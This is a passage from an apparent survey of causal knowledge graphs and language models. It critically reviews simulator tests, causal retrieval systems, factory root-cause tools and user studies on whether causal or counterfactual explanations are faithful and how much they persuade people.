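When a stored fact records something a person can do, people can make the same change to the model's input and to the world. Yu and Ha tried this with Pulse, a simulator of human physiology. They trained LiFTER on simulated battlefield casualties to predict death or survival from each patient's condition, injuries and treatment. The test set contained eight patients who died without treatment, and LiFTER correctly predicted seven of the deaths. For six of these seven, the search found a treatment and a time to give it that changed LiFTER's prediction to survival.

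They then restarted Pulse with the same patient and injuries and applied the treatment at the proposed time. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, carried out in simulation. Five of the six patients survived to the end of the 75-minute simulation. One of the five had a severe leg wound and had died after 15 minutes in the simulation without treatment. None of the four treatment times in the existing simulations had saved this patient, but applying a tourniquet after 30 seconds did.

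Five survivors out of six is encouraging, but Yu and Ha present the result only as a proof of concept. LiFTER had learned from the same simulator, so agreement between them is weak evidence about real patients. Some of the patients might have survived with treatment at almost any time. For one of the five survivors, three later treatments had already worked in earlier simulations. Applying the same treatments at random times would show how much LiFTER's choice of time contributed.

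The sixth patient had a liver wound and would have died after 64 minutes without treatment. LiFTER predicted that packing the wound at 6.5 minutes would save the patient. In Pulse, the patient's circulation still collapsed at about 29 minutes, although packing the wound later had saved the same patient in previous simulations. Yu and Ha could not tell whether LiFTER was wrong or the two programs had represented the treatment differently. Rerunning LiFTER alone could not have revealed the disagreement, because it would have predicted survival every time.

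## Language models that answer from a causal graph

TLogic applies explicit rules to stored facts, so Yu and Ha could list the facts behind each answer. A language model can also predict from stored facts if a program writes them into its prompt, but it doesn't produce a list of the facts it used. When it answers correctly and cites a causal path, the path may have determined the answer. The model may instead have learned the answer in training and cited the path because the prompt asked for a citation.

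Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for material relevant to a question and adds it to the language model's prompt.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a road-safety officer asks whether there would be fewer collisions if phones stopped working in moving cars. The system either loads the collision graph or has a language model extract one from documents. It then takes four steps:

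1. It finds the nodes closest in meaning to the question, here "phone use" and "collision".
2. It follows the edges from those nodes and keeps the paths that seem relevant.
3. It writes the paths out as text.
4. It asks the language model to answer from the text and cite the facts it used.

The text might read:

```
Fact 1: Phone use causes distraction.
Fact 2: Distraction causes sudden lane changes.
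Fact 3: Sudden lane changes cause collisions.
Fact 4: A slippery road causes sudden lane changes.
```

The model could reply that there would be fewer collisions, because drivers would be less distracted and make fewer sudden lane changes (facts 1 to 3), although slippery roads would still cause some (fact 4). This answer is sensible, but the model has not calculated the result of do(phone use = none), which requires the network's probability tables, and those are not in the text. If the officer asks how many collisions the change would prevent, the model can only guess or decline to answer.

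The reply is accurate if blocking phones would reduce collisions. It is traceable if the officer can follow each citation to a source that supports the claim. It is faithful only if facts 1 to 3 determined the answer. A model that learned from its training data that phones cause crashes could give an accurate reply with correct citations, yet give the same answer even if the graph were empty.

### Retrieving causes from documents

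*CausalRAG* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) follows this pipeline, except that the edges in its graph need not be causal. A language model extracts concepts and relationships from the documents. For each question, the program finds the three nodes closest to the question and follows the edges from them for three steps. A language model then identifies causal paths in this material and writes a report on them, which is used to produce the answer. The system therefore relies on the language model to judge what is causal each time a question is asked.

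In one example, a user asks how combinations of influence tactics affect the chance of winning a sales contract. CausalRAG finds a path from influence tactics to buyer attention to the contract award, so its answer can explain that buyer attention mediates the effect. Ordinary RAG finds passages about influence tactics but not this mechanism. CausalRAG's answer is a useful domain explanation if the marketing paper it came from is right.

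The language model could easily judge relations to be causal when they are not. To show that relevant facts need not be similar in meaning, Wang and colleagues write that diapers and beer may be causally connected, but this pair is best known as an example of a correlation in shopping data.

CausalRAG, tested with GPT-4o-mini on questions that a language model had written about academic papers, scored 78.0 out of 100 for faithfulness, compared with 67.4 for HippoRAG2, an earlier graph-based system. Faithfulness here means agreement with the reference documents, so the score is evidence about traceability, but it would be just as high if the model had answered from memory and happened to agree with them. The test was also small, with documents totaling 21,285 tokens (words or pieces of words), not much more than the single 16,000-token paper in the sales example.

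The same lead researcher and a partly different team tested CausalRAG again on ten datasets, nine of them much larger, with gpt-5-nano as the language model. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRAG2*, compared it with a successor and several other systems. Five datasets contain open-ended questions about academic papers, and the other five are standard question-answering sets. The table shows the average F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer:

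| System | Academic papers | Standard questions |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.0 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary RAG | 33.8 | 8.3 |
| LeanRAG, a graph grouped by meaning | 37.9 | 31.1 |
| CausalRAG | 36.7 | 24.1 |
| CausalRAG2 | 39.8 | 39.6 |

LeanRAG has no causal step, but it scored higher than CausalRAG on nine of the ten datasets. This is a strong reason to doubt that causal paths explain CausalRAG's earlier lead over other graph-based systems. CausalRAG2 did better than both, but its lead over LeanRAG on the academic papers was only 1.8 points.

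CausalRAG2 divides its graph into modules of closely connected facts and asks a language model whether the summaries of two distant modules are causally related. If so, it adds a "gate" that lets the search jump between them. A language model then filters the retrieved facts, with instructions to separate causal support from spurious associations. When Wang and colleagues added the modules or the gates alone, the system found more of the relevant evidence but gave worse answers. The answers improved when they added the filter as well.

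The filter might help because it selects causes, or just because it removes irrelevant material. In their ablation study, the researchers switched off parts of the system, but they did not test a filter whose instructions specified relevance without mentioning causation. That test would separate the two explanations.

The gates have no direction, so a gate between modules about rain and flooding doesn't record which causes the other. Intervening on flooding requires cutting its incoming arrows, but the gates don't show which arrows those are. Wang and colleagues say they use "causal" to mean logical dependencies and sequences of events described in the text. *CDF-RAG* (2025) describes a related system that does store directions. A classifier extracts cause-effect pairs from text, and GPT-4 checks them before they enter the graph.

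Finding a cause is different from working out what would happen without it. *Causal-Counterfactual RAG* (2025) describes such "what if" testing as underexplored in retrieval systems.

### Changing the prompt

In *When to Trust*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) treat changes to a prompt as interventions. Their system, Ca2KG, is meant to improve calibration, the match between a system's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated system reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Ca2KG uses ordinary knowledge graphs, such as one about films and their directors, so the facts it retrieves are seldom causal.

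Ca2KG first prompts the language model to answer from the retrieved paths. It then prompts for an answer twice more with the same paths, once telling the model to assume that its answer was wrong because the paths were of poor quality, and once telling it to assume that it had used the paths badly.

Setting the prompt from outside is an intervention on the model's input. Ca2KG gives all three prompts to every question, so the question doesn't affect which prompts the model receives and there is no confounding to adjust for. Ren and colleagues nevertheless use the backdoor criterion, because their causal diagram has an arrow from the question to the choice of prompt and so treats the question as a confounder.

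However, the intervention changes the prompt's statements about the paths, not the paths themselves. If the answer changes, the model may have found a better path, or it may have deferred to the prompt's claim that it was wrong. Testing whether the answer depended on a path would require removing or altering that path.

The next step also discards most of the information from the intervention. Suppose the question is who directed a film, and the three prompts produce the answers Lucas, Spielberg and Lucas. A final prompt has the language model count the votes and assign the same shares to all three prompts, so Lucas gets 0.67 and Spielberg 0.33 in every prompt's row. Ren and colleagues interpret each row as the effect of one prompt, but the second row gives Lucas 0.67 even though the second prompt produced Spielberg.

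The final score for an answer is its average share, multiplied by one minus the difference between its highest and lowest shares. The second factor is supposed to penalise unstable answers. Because all the rows are identical, the difference is always zero, and the score for Lucas is 0.67 × (1 − 0) = 0.67. The scoring is therefore equivalent to a majority vote if the language model follows its instructions.

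The method still performed well. These are the results with GPT-3.5, an old model, with accuracy first and calibration error second (lower is better):

| Version | MetaQA, one step | MetaQA, three steps | WebQSP, one step | WebQSP, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 55.4%, 0.433 | 17.7%, 0.821 | 34.0%, 0.646 | 3.1%, 0.908 |
| Ca2KG without the altered prompts | 86.5%, 0.134 | 81.7%, 0.172 | 75.2%, 0.245 | 79.1%, 0.213 |
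| Ca2KG | 87.6%, 0.067 | 89.6%, 0.055 | 76.9%, 0.196 | 81.9%, 0.108 |

Most of the improvement remained without the altered prompts, including at least 89% of the gain in accuracy on every dataset. Something else, perhaps the wording of the first prompt, must account for what remained. The altered prompts did reduce the calibration error further, as a vote would. With only one answer, the vote is always unanimous and the confidence is 1, so the calibration error should equal the share of wrong answers. In the middle row, the two differ by about 0.01 or less on all four datasets.

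Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Com²*, use "intervention" differently. They had gpt-4o-mini write chains of five events, then interrupt some of them with a sudden event and write a new outcome. For example, a crew might arrive with pumps just before rain floods an underpass. This resembles do(flood = none) if the new event sets a variable in the chain, but the correct answer comes from the language model's story, not from a calculation.

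GPT-4o correctly answered 80.6% of the simple questions about a chain's outcome, 68.8% of the counterfactual questions and only 32.2% of the intervention questions. This surprised Xiong and colleagues, who expected counterfactuals to be hardest, but Pearl's hierarchy ranks questions by the information needed to answer them, which need not match how hard a multiple-choice question is. Even gpt-4o-mini, which had written the material, chose the expected answer to only 31.4% of the intervention questions. People who could see the causal graphs got 92% right across all question types, so the questions may be hard to answer without the graph.

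### Cutting the wrong arrows

*From Document Layout to Causal Topology* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits the graph itself. A language model reads documents and extracts dated events, the causal edges between them and a reason for each edge. If the question is what would have happened without some event, the model names the event and chooses an edit. A program, TCR-Agent, makes the edit and writes out the changed graph as text, and the language model answers from this text and the original documents.

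Yang and colleagues write that the edit is equivalent to the do-operator because it cuts the event's incoming edges. But their formula for the "cut_edges" operation deletes the outgoing edges and keeps the incoming ones, which is closer to deleting a triple than to an intervention.

Suppose a distracted driver on a slippery road changed lanes and crashed, and the question is whether the car would have crashed if the driver had been attentive. After the outgoing edge is gone, the text might read:

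```
Phone use caused the distraction.
The slippery road caused the lane change.
The lane change caused the collision.
```

The intervention do(distraction = none) would instead give:

```
The driver was not distracted.
Distraction causes lane changes.
A slippery road causes lane changes.
Lane changes cause collisions.
```

Both versions leave the slippery road as a possible cause of the crash, so the language model could reach the same answer from either. The first version still states that the driver was distracted, which contradicts the question, but this doesn't matter if the model is asked only about later events.

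The answers can differ when the event prevented something. Suppose a driver avoided a pedestrian by braking, and the question is what would have happened without the braking. The intervention sets braking to "no" and keeps the link between braking and the pedestrian's safety, so the model can work out that the car would probably have hit the pedestrian. The implemented edit deletes that link, so the text no longer shows that braking mattered, and the model may answer that the pedestrian would have been safe anyway.

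Cutting the incoming edges alone would not be enough either. In the first example, it would remove the link from phone use to distraction but leave the distraction and its link to the lane change. A model reading this text could reasonably conclude that the driver was still distracted and would still have crashed. The do-operator avoids this by also setting the variable to a new value.

TCR-Agent's other operation, "remove", deletes the event but keeps some of the neighbouring edges so that the story stays connected. If those edges linked phone use directly to the lane change, phone use would still affect the lane change after the distraction was removed.

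A later step could undo the edit. The language model has to check the edited graph against the original documents and correct any errors. But a counterfactual graph is supposed to disagree with the documents, which describe what actually happened. A model that followed this instruction literally would restore the deleted edge.

On the researchers' own benchmark of questions about time and causes, TCR-Agent with GPT-5.4 still answered 70.4% correctly, compared with 59.2% for the best earlier prompting method and 51.3% for a standard prompt. Language models wrote the questions and judged the answers, although a human check of 200 judgements gave an accuracy within 1.5 percentage points of the models' result. Without the graph edit, the score fell to 67.5%. The drop may have been larger on counterfactual questions, which are only one of the benchmark's five types. Many counterfactual questions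 depend on rules in the text, such as how many votes a candidate needed, so a model could answer some of them by arithmetic without a causal graph.

### Did the model use the graph?

Yang and colleagues also damaged the graph and ran the system again on 500 questions. In one test they deleted edges at random, and in the other they replaced the text of events with irrelevant material. They repeated both with a version that lacked the step of reasoning from the graph and the documents together:

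| Change to the graph | Full system | Without the combined step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 65.2% |
| 15% of edges deleted | 68.5% | 58.2% |
| 30% of events replaced | 57.2% | 42.3% |

The last row is good evidence that the model uses the graph, because replacing events would have no effect if it did not use them. Without the combined step, a badly damaged graph gave worse results than the standard prompt with no graph.

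The edges seem to matter much less to the full system. Deleting 15% of them at random lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. If every correct answer had needed an intact chain of three edges, 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 61% of the chains would have survived, and accuracy would have fallen to about 43%. Some questions may need no edges, and the model can find many of the missing links in the original documents. Yang and colleagues present this as robustness, and it does help accuracy, but it also means that a cited edge may have been unnecessary for the answer.

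In Song and colleagues' driving experiment, replacing the decision in the model's written reasoning hardly changed its planning score, because the model could rely on the car's recorded motion. Damaging the text of TCR-Agent's events had a much larger effect, so supplied facts can influence an answer more than a model's own stated reasons do. The tasks and models are too different to compare directly, but both models had a second source of information that let them bypass the explanation.

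The scores without retrieval in the CausalRAG2 experiments suggest that some answers also came from the model's memory. On questions about psychology papers, gpt-5-nano had an F1 score of 22.9 with no documents and 44.4 with CausalRAG2. Some of the 22.9 comes from common words, but the model probably knew part of the material. On HotpotQA, a standard dataset, CausalRAG2 had the best F1 score although six other systems retrieved more of the relevant evidence. It may have used its evidence better or relied more on what the model already knew.

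Reversing an edge would be a stronger test than deleting one, because the model could fill in a deleted edge from common knowledge. Yang and colleagues did not try this. Suppose the graph stated that lane changes cause distraction, and someone asked whether preventing lane changes would make drivers more attentive. A model that followed the graph would answer yes. The better answer is no, which a model would give if it relied on common knowledge instead. Developers who want accuracy therefore have a good reason to prefer a model that ignores false edges. But if a model relies on common knowledge whenever it conflicts with the graph, its citations are weak evidence that the graph determined its answers when the two agree.

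Invented facts would avoid this problem, since the model could not have learned them in training. A researcher could write documents about a fictional machine, ask the model what would happen if one part failed, then remove the fact it cited from both the graph and the documents and ask again. If the answer changed more often than when the researcher removed an uncited fact, the citations would be evidence of which facts the model relied on, but not of how it combined them.

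Analysing the written answer cannot replace this test. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) presents WhatIfBench, a benchmark that turns a model's answer to a counterfactual question into a causal graph. The instructions for building the graph forbid adding causal claims that are not in the answer. Such a graph can reveal gaps or contradictions in the stated argument, but a model could write a coherent argument for an answer it reached another way.

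*Causal-Audit* (2026) instead proposes building explicit causal chains towards the variable in question and using the language model only as a "causal evaluator". If a program computed the final answer from those evaluations alone, the chain would faithfully explain that last step, as a behaviour tree does for a robot, but not why the language model accepted each link.

Yang and colleagues' second system, TCR-Former, replaces the written graph with learned lists of numbers inside a neural network. It answered 75.7% of the benchmark's questions correctly, more than TCR-Agent with GPT-5.4, but it had the advantage of training on the benchmark's training set. For a counterfactual question, it blocks the flow of information both to and from the event, so it does not implement the do-operator either. It also has no written edges for a user to check or cite.

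## Field demonstrations and studies with people

A factory is a good place to test a causal explanation, because an engineer can change the setting identified as the cause and see whether the fault goes away. Researchers have demonstrated causal graphs on two production lines since 2024, but they did not run this test. They compared the named causes with people's labels, if they checked them at all.

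### A toy rocket and a sensor factory

In *Causal Neurosymbolic AI*, Jaimini and colleagues propose to apply their three-layer architecture to a test line at the University of South Carolina, where four robots and four conveyors assemble a toy rocket from a base, two body parts and a nose. Sensors record the robots' joint angles and grip, the conveyors' speed and temperature, and the state of the stoppers and safety doors. When a rocket is incomplete, the system would use link prediction to rank possible causes, such as a failed stopper or a part that a robot missed.

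The article presents this as a design, without results. In *Causal Neuro-Symbolic AI for Root Cause Analysis in Smart Manufacturing*, a short 2024 conference paper, Jaimini, Henson and colleagues say they used data from the rocket line and a simulation package to demonstrate the approach's effectiveness, but they give no figures and describe no check of the causes. Such a check would have been easy in a simulation, which can be rerun with one setting changed.

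*CausalTrace* (Shyalika, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the rocket line. Its larger team includes everyone who wrote the first two papers. The system uses a causal discovery program instead of link prediction to find causal edges in the sensor data. When a rocket is incomplete, it ranks the possible causes by the strength of their causal paths and by how far each sensor reading is from its normal range. A knowledge graph and an ontology add descriptions, units and limits on which edges are plausible.

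| Version | MRR for root causes | Top two causes that were correct | Word overlap with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by correlation | 0.50 | 51% | Not reported |
| CausalTrace without the knowledge graph and ontology | Not reported | Not reported | 0.56 |
| Full CausalTrace | 0.92 | 97% | 0.91 |

Experts defined the correct causes, so the scores measure agreement with expert judgement. CausalTrace scores much higher than a ranking by correlation alone, but the causal arrows may not be the reason, because CausalTrace also uses normal ranges set by experts and the correlation ranking does not. The table also doesn't show whether the knowledge graph helped to find causes, because the version without it was scored only on the wording of its answers.

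There are also reasons to doubt the arrows themselves. Two discovery programs analysed the same eight variables, and one found 20 arrows while the other found 15, so they disagreed about at least five. To remove unreliable arrows, Shyalika and colleagues rerun the discovery program on random resamples of the data and give each arrow a score:

```
stability = 1 / (1 + standard deviation of the arrow's strength)
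```

The paper describes the score as based on how often an arrow appears, but the printed calculation uses only the resamples in which the arrow appeared. An arrow that appeared in only one of 100 resamples would have no spread and would get a perfect score of 1. Even a corrected score would not detect confounding, which produces the same false arrow in every resample.

CausalTrace also runs a "counterfactual" check on each arrow. It predicts how much the effect would change if the cause went from a low value to a high one, then compares this prediction with the difference between records where the cause was low and records where it was high. Nobody sets the cause, so the check tests only association. The false arrow from ice-cream sales to drownings would pass, because its predicted effect equals the difference in the records.

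The most realistic case is a Bosch plant in South Carolina that makes oxygen sensors. Robots there put each sensor through a sequence of 12 types of grind, and the plant scraps about 4% of its output, at a cost of roughly $15 million a year. In the 2026 paper *CausalPulse*, Shyalika, Jaimini and colleagues describe a system they are now deploying on the line to look for the causes of grinding faults.

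Domain experts wrote rules for this system under which a setting, such as the grinding angle, can affect measurements only at the same step or later, and a measurement can affect only later measurements. The discovery program must follow these rules, which determine the direction of many arrows that the data alone would not, and exclude some false arrows.

The paper's abstract gives an overall success rate of 98.73% for the plant's data. That figure measures whether the system planned the right steps, ran the right tools, reused earlier results and coordinated its parts. The system scored much lower on identifying the causes of faults. Its top-ranked cause was correct for 44% of the faults, and at least one of its top three was correct for 73%. On average, 46% of the causes it named were correct, and it found 40% of the causes it should have found.

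Even these scores depend on doubtful labels. Shyalika and colleagues inspected each fault and labelled the variables that had changed at that moment as its causes. They would have missed a setting that drifted an hour earlier, even if it was the root cause, and might have labelled a variable that changed because of the fault. An engineer could get better evidence by changing the blamed grinding depth for one batch of sensors, leaving it alone for another and comparing the faults. Shyalika and colleagues plan to add a component that automates process changes, which could supply this evidence if the plant kept some batches unchanged for comparison.

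Neither factory system explains the model that raises the alarm. CausalPulse detects faults with fixed limits, a neural network that combines images with sensor readings, or a program that looks for unusual combinations of values. A separate program then searches for causes in the grinding process. If the detector flagged a normal sensor because of a smudge on the camera, the search would still return a ranked list of grinding settings, and an operator could easily take those settings as the reason for the alarm.

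### Driving scenes and medicine

In the two-page paper *Causal Knowledge Graph for Scene Understanding in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Jaimini, Henson and Sheth built a CausalKG graph from PandaSet, a public dataset of real street scenes. They estimated the effects from the data and reported several findings, but without numbers. Stop lines had a larger effect on pedestrians who were pushing a stroller or carrying something, such as a backpack or an umbrella, than on others. When jaywalking, these pedestrians also had a larger effect on whether vehicles stopped. Jaimini and colleagues suggest that people carrying things follow the rules more closely and that drivers are more alert to them.

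The paper does not report checking these claims with experts or interventions, and there are simpler explanations. Cities paint stop lines at busy junctions, where many people would be carrying shopping anyway. Painting a new line on a quiet street might not change who walks there. The paper also defines jaywalking as walking in a scene without a stop line, which seems to include someone on the sidewalk of an ordinary street.

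It also claims that a vehicle will keep moving if a pedestrian is standing at a stop line that the vehicle fails to identify. A scene with no stop line is poor evidence for what the vehicle's software does when it misses one. An engineer could test the claim by rerunning the software with the line hidden from it.

Medicine has better causal evidence from randomised trials, but medical knowledge graphs often include weaker evidence too. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) warns that methods guided by biomedical knowledge depend on sources that may present correlation as causation. *DoAtlas-1* (2026) describes a more careful design for clinical evidence. Its graph supports six kinds of query, including interventions, counterfactuals and effects through a mediator, and runs a query only when the necessary information is complete. It splits an effect between pathways only if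 the conditions for identifying the separate effects hold. The paper also claims real-world validation. Agreement with new randomised trials would strongly support the stored effects. Patient records would provide weaker support because they could share the confounding in the original evidence.

*Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026) reports a pilot study on heart disease in which a language model chooses between options for a clinical scenario under three conditions. The model receives either no graph, facts about what each treatment is for and its side effects, or a causal chain from the treatment through a biological process to the patient's outcome. The scoring compares the chain the model cites with a preset chain of four facts, so the test's design favours the condition that supplies a causal chain.

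In the causal condition, those four facts are in the prompt, so the model can copy them verbatim. Without a graph, it has no fact identifiers to cite and must leave the field empty or invent them. A higher score for the causal graph on this measure would therefore show only that the model can copy the chain, not that the mechanism is right for the patient or that the model chose the treatment because of it.

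### What people learn from explanations

No published study appears to have given users explanations from a causal knowledge graph and measured whether the explanations improved their understanding or decisions. The nearest evidence is an evaluation of CausalTrace in which three manufacturing experts and three computer scientists rated how well its answers matched reference answers, giving an average of 4.59 out of 5. The high ratings suggest that the answers are sensible, but Shyalika and colleagues did not test whether operators would find faults sooner with them or notice when one was wrong.

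Psychologists have run controlled experiments on explanations from simpler sources. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin told participants they were testing an app that decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some participants read causal explanations, for example that a man was under the limit because he had drunk on a full stomach. Others read the counterfactual version, that he would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Another set of participants saw the same cases relabelled as an app's decisions about unfamiliar chemicals.

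All participants rated the explanations for 16 cases and then judged 16 new cases without seeing the app's answer. In two of the four experiments, they predicted the app's decision, and in the other two, they decided for themselves whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The experimenters counted an answer as accurate if it matched the app's decision, even when the app was wrong.

| Participants | App's decisions | Task | Rated more helpful | More accurate answers |
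|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | Correct | Predict the app | Counterfactual | No difference |
| 173 | Correct | Decide for oneself | No significant difference | Counterfactual |
| 184 | Wrong | Predict the app | No difference | No difference |
| 186 | Wrong | Decide for oneself | No significant difference | No difference |

In the experiment with 177 people, participants found the counterfactuals more satisfying but understood the app no better with them, as measured by how well they predicted its output. Their accuracy was 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, where guessing would give 50%.

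In the experiment with 173 participants, people made better decisions with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, but the effect was small and inconsistent. Counterfactuals led to better decisions on eight of the 16 cases, and causal explanations did on six. Every participant received some explanation, so the experiments did not test whether either kind is better than none.

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of an AI system. One group saw only the AI's estimate, without an explanation, and another also saw how much each feature mattered. A third group saw a single counterfactual, such as the exact floor area that would have changed the estimate, and a fourth saw a range of values instead of one.

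When people could see the AI's estimate, those shown ranges came significantly closer to the true price than those shown no explanation, while those shown the other two kinds of explanation did not. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues call the result evidence of the "superiority" of ranges.

They also interpret the smaller errors as better understanding of the model, which is doubtful because a participant could get closer to the true price just by trusting a good estimate. In a more direct test that followed, participants had to predict the AI's estimates for new houses, and no kind of explanation made a significant difference. An explanation can therefore help someone use a model's answer without helping them predict what the model will do in new cases.

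Earlier studies disagree about how counterfactual explanations affect users' trust and predictions. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites one study in which counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions, and another, by Wang and Yin, in which they improved predictions but did not reliably raise trust. Developers who ask users only whether they like an explanation could easily choose the wrong one. Röber and colleagues cite a 2023 count in which only 7% of papers proposing a way to generate counterfactual explanations included any evaluation with users.

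### Trust in a wrong answer

A causal explanation can make an answer more convincing even if it is false. In *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations*, a thesis with 13 experiments and 2,756 participants, Dai (2025) found that people preferred to explain symptoms by a treatable disease rather than an untreatable one, although treatability is not evidence that a patient has the disease. Their preference for simple explanations was even stronger, and a graph can satisfy it by returning one short path and leaving out the other causes.

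In five of Dai's experiments, participants faced risky choices in which most people choose the same option. Participants switched to the unusual option when an AI system proposed it and gave a counterfactual explanation. Switching is not a mistake in the standard version of such problems, because the options have the same expected result. But the experiments show that an explanation can change a decision, and the effect does not seem to require the explanation to be true.

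The house-price study provides further evidence of persuasion. In its last part, participants chose between their own estimate and the AI's. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI's significantly more often than those without explanations, although they were no better at predicting the AI. The extra trust was probably useful here, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, but it would do harm if the AI were less accurate than its users.

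There is also good evidence that people resist false explanations when they know the subject. In the Dublin experiments with a wrong app, the explanations reversed cause and effect, so that drinking less would put someone over the limit. Participants rated these explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals. Their answers matched the alcohol app's wrong decisions 42% to 43% of the time, which is below chance, compared with 52% to 53% for the chemical app. The wrong app was no more persuasive with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones. Dai also found that, without an explanation, people were less willing to switch to an unusual option when an AI system suggested it than when a human expert did.

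The resistance made it harder for people to understand the model. After 16 cases in which the alcohol app was always wrong, people still predicted that it would follow the facts about alcohol. They seem to have relied on what they knew about the world instead of what they had seen the app do. Someone who reads a domain explanation from a causal graph could make the same mistake and expect the model to be right wherever the explanation makes sense.

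The danger is therefore greatest when users cannot judge the causal explanation themselves, as with the chemical app. At the Bosch plant, a new operator might accept an implausible cause that an experienced one might reject. CausalPulse prints each causal path with a "causal significance" to four decimal places, such as 0.4316, which looks precise even though the top-ranked cause matched the labels for fewer than half of the faults. The plant could test whether the display misleads operators by showing some of them the causal path and others only the list of suspected settings, including known wrong answers in both, and counting how many each group catches.
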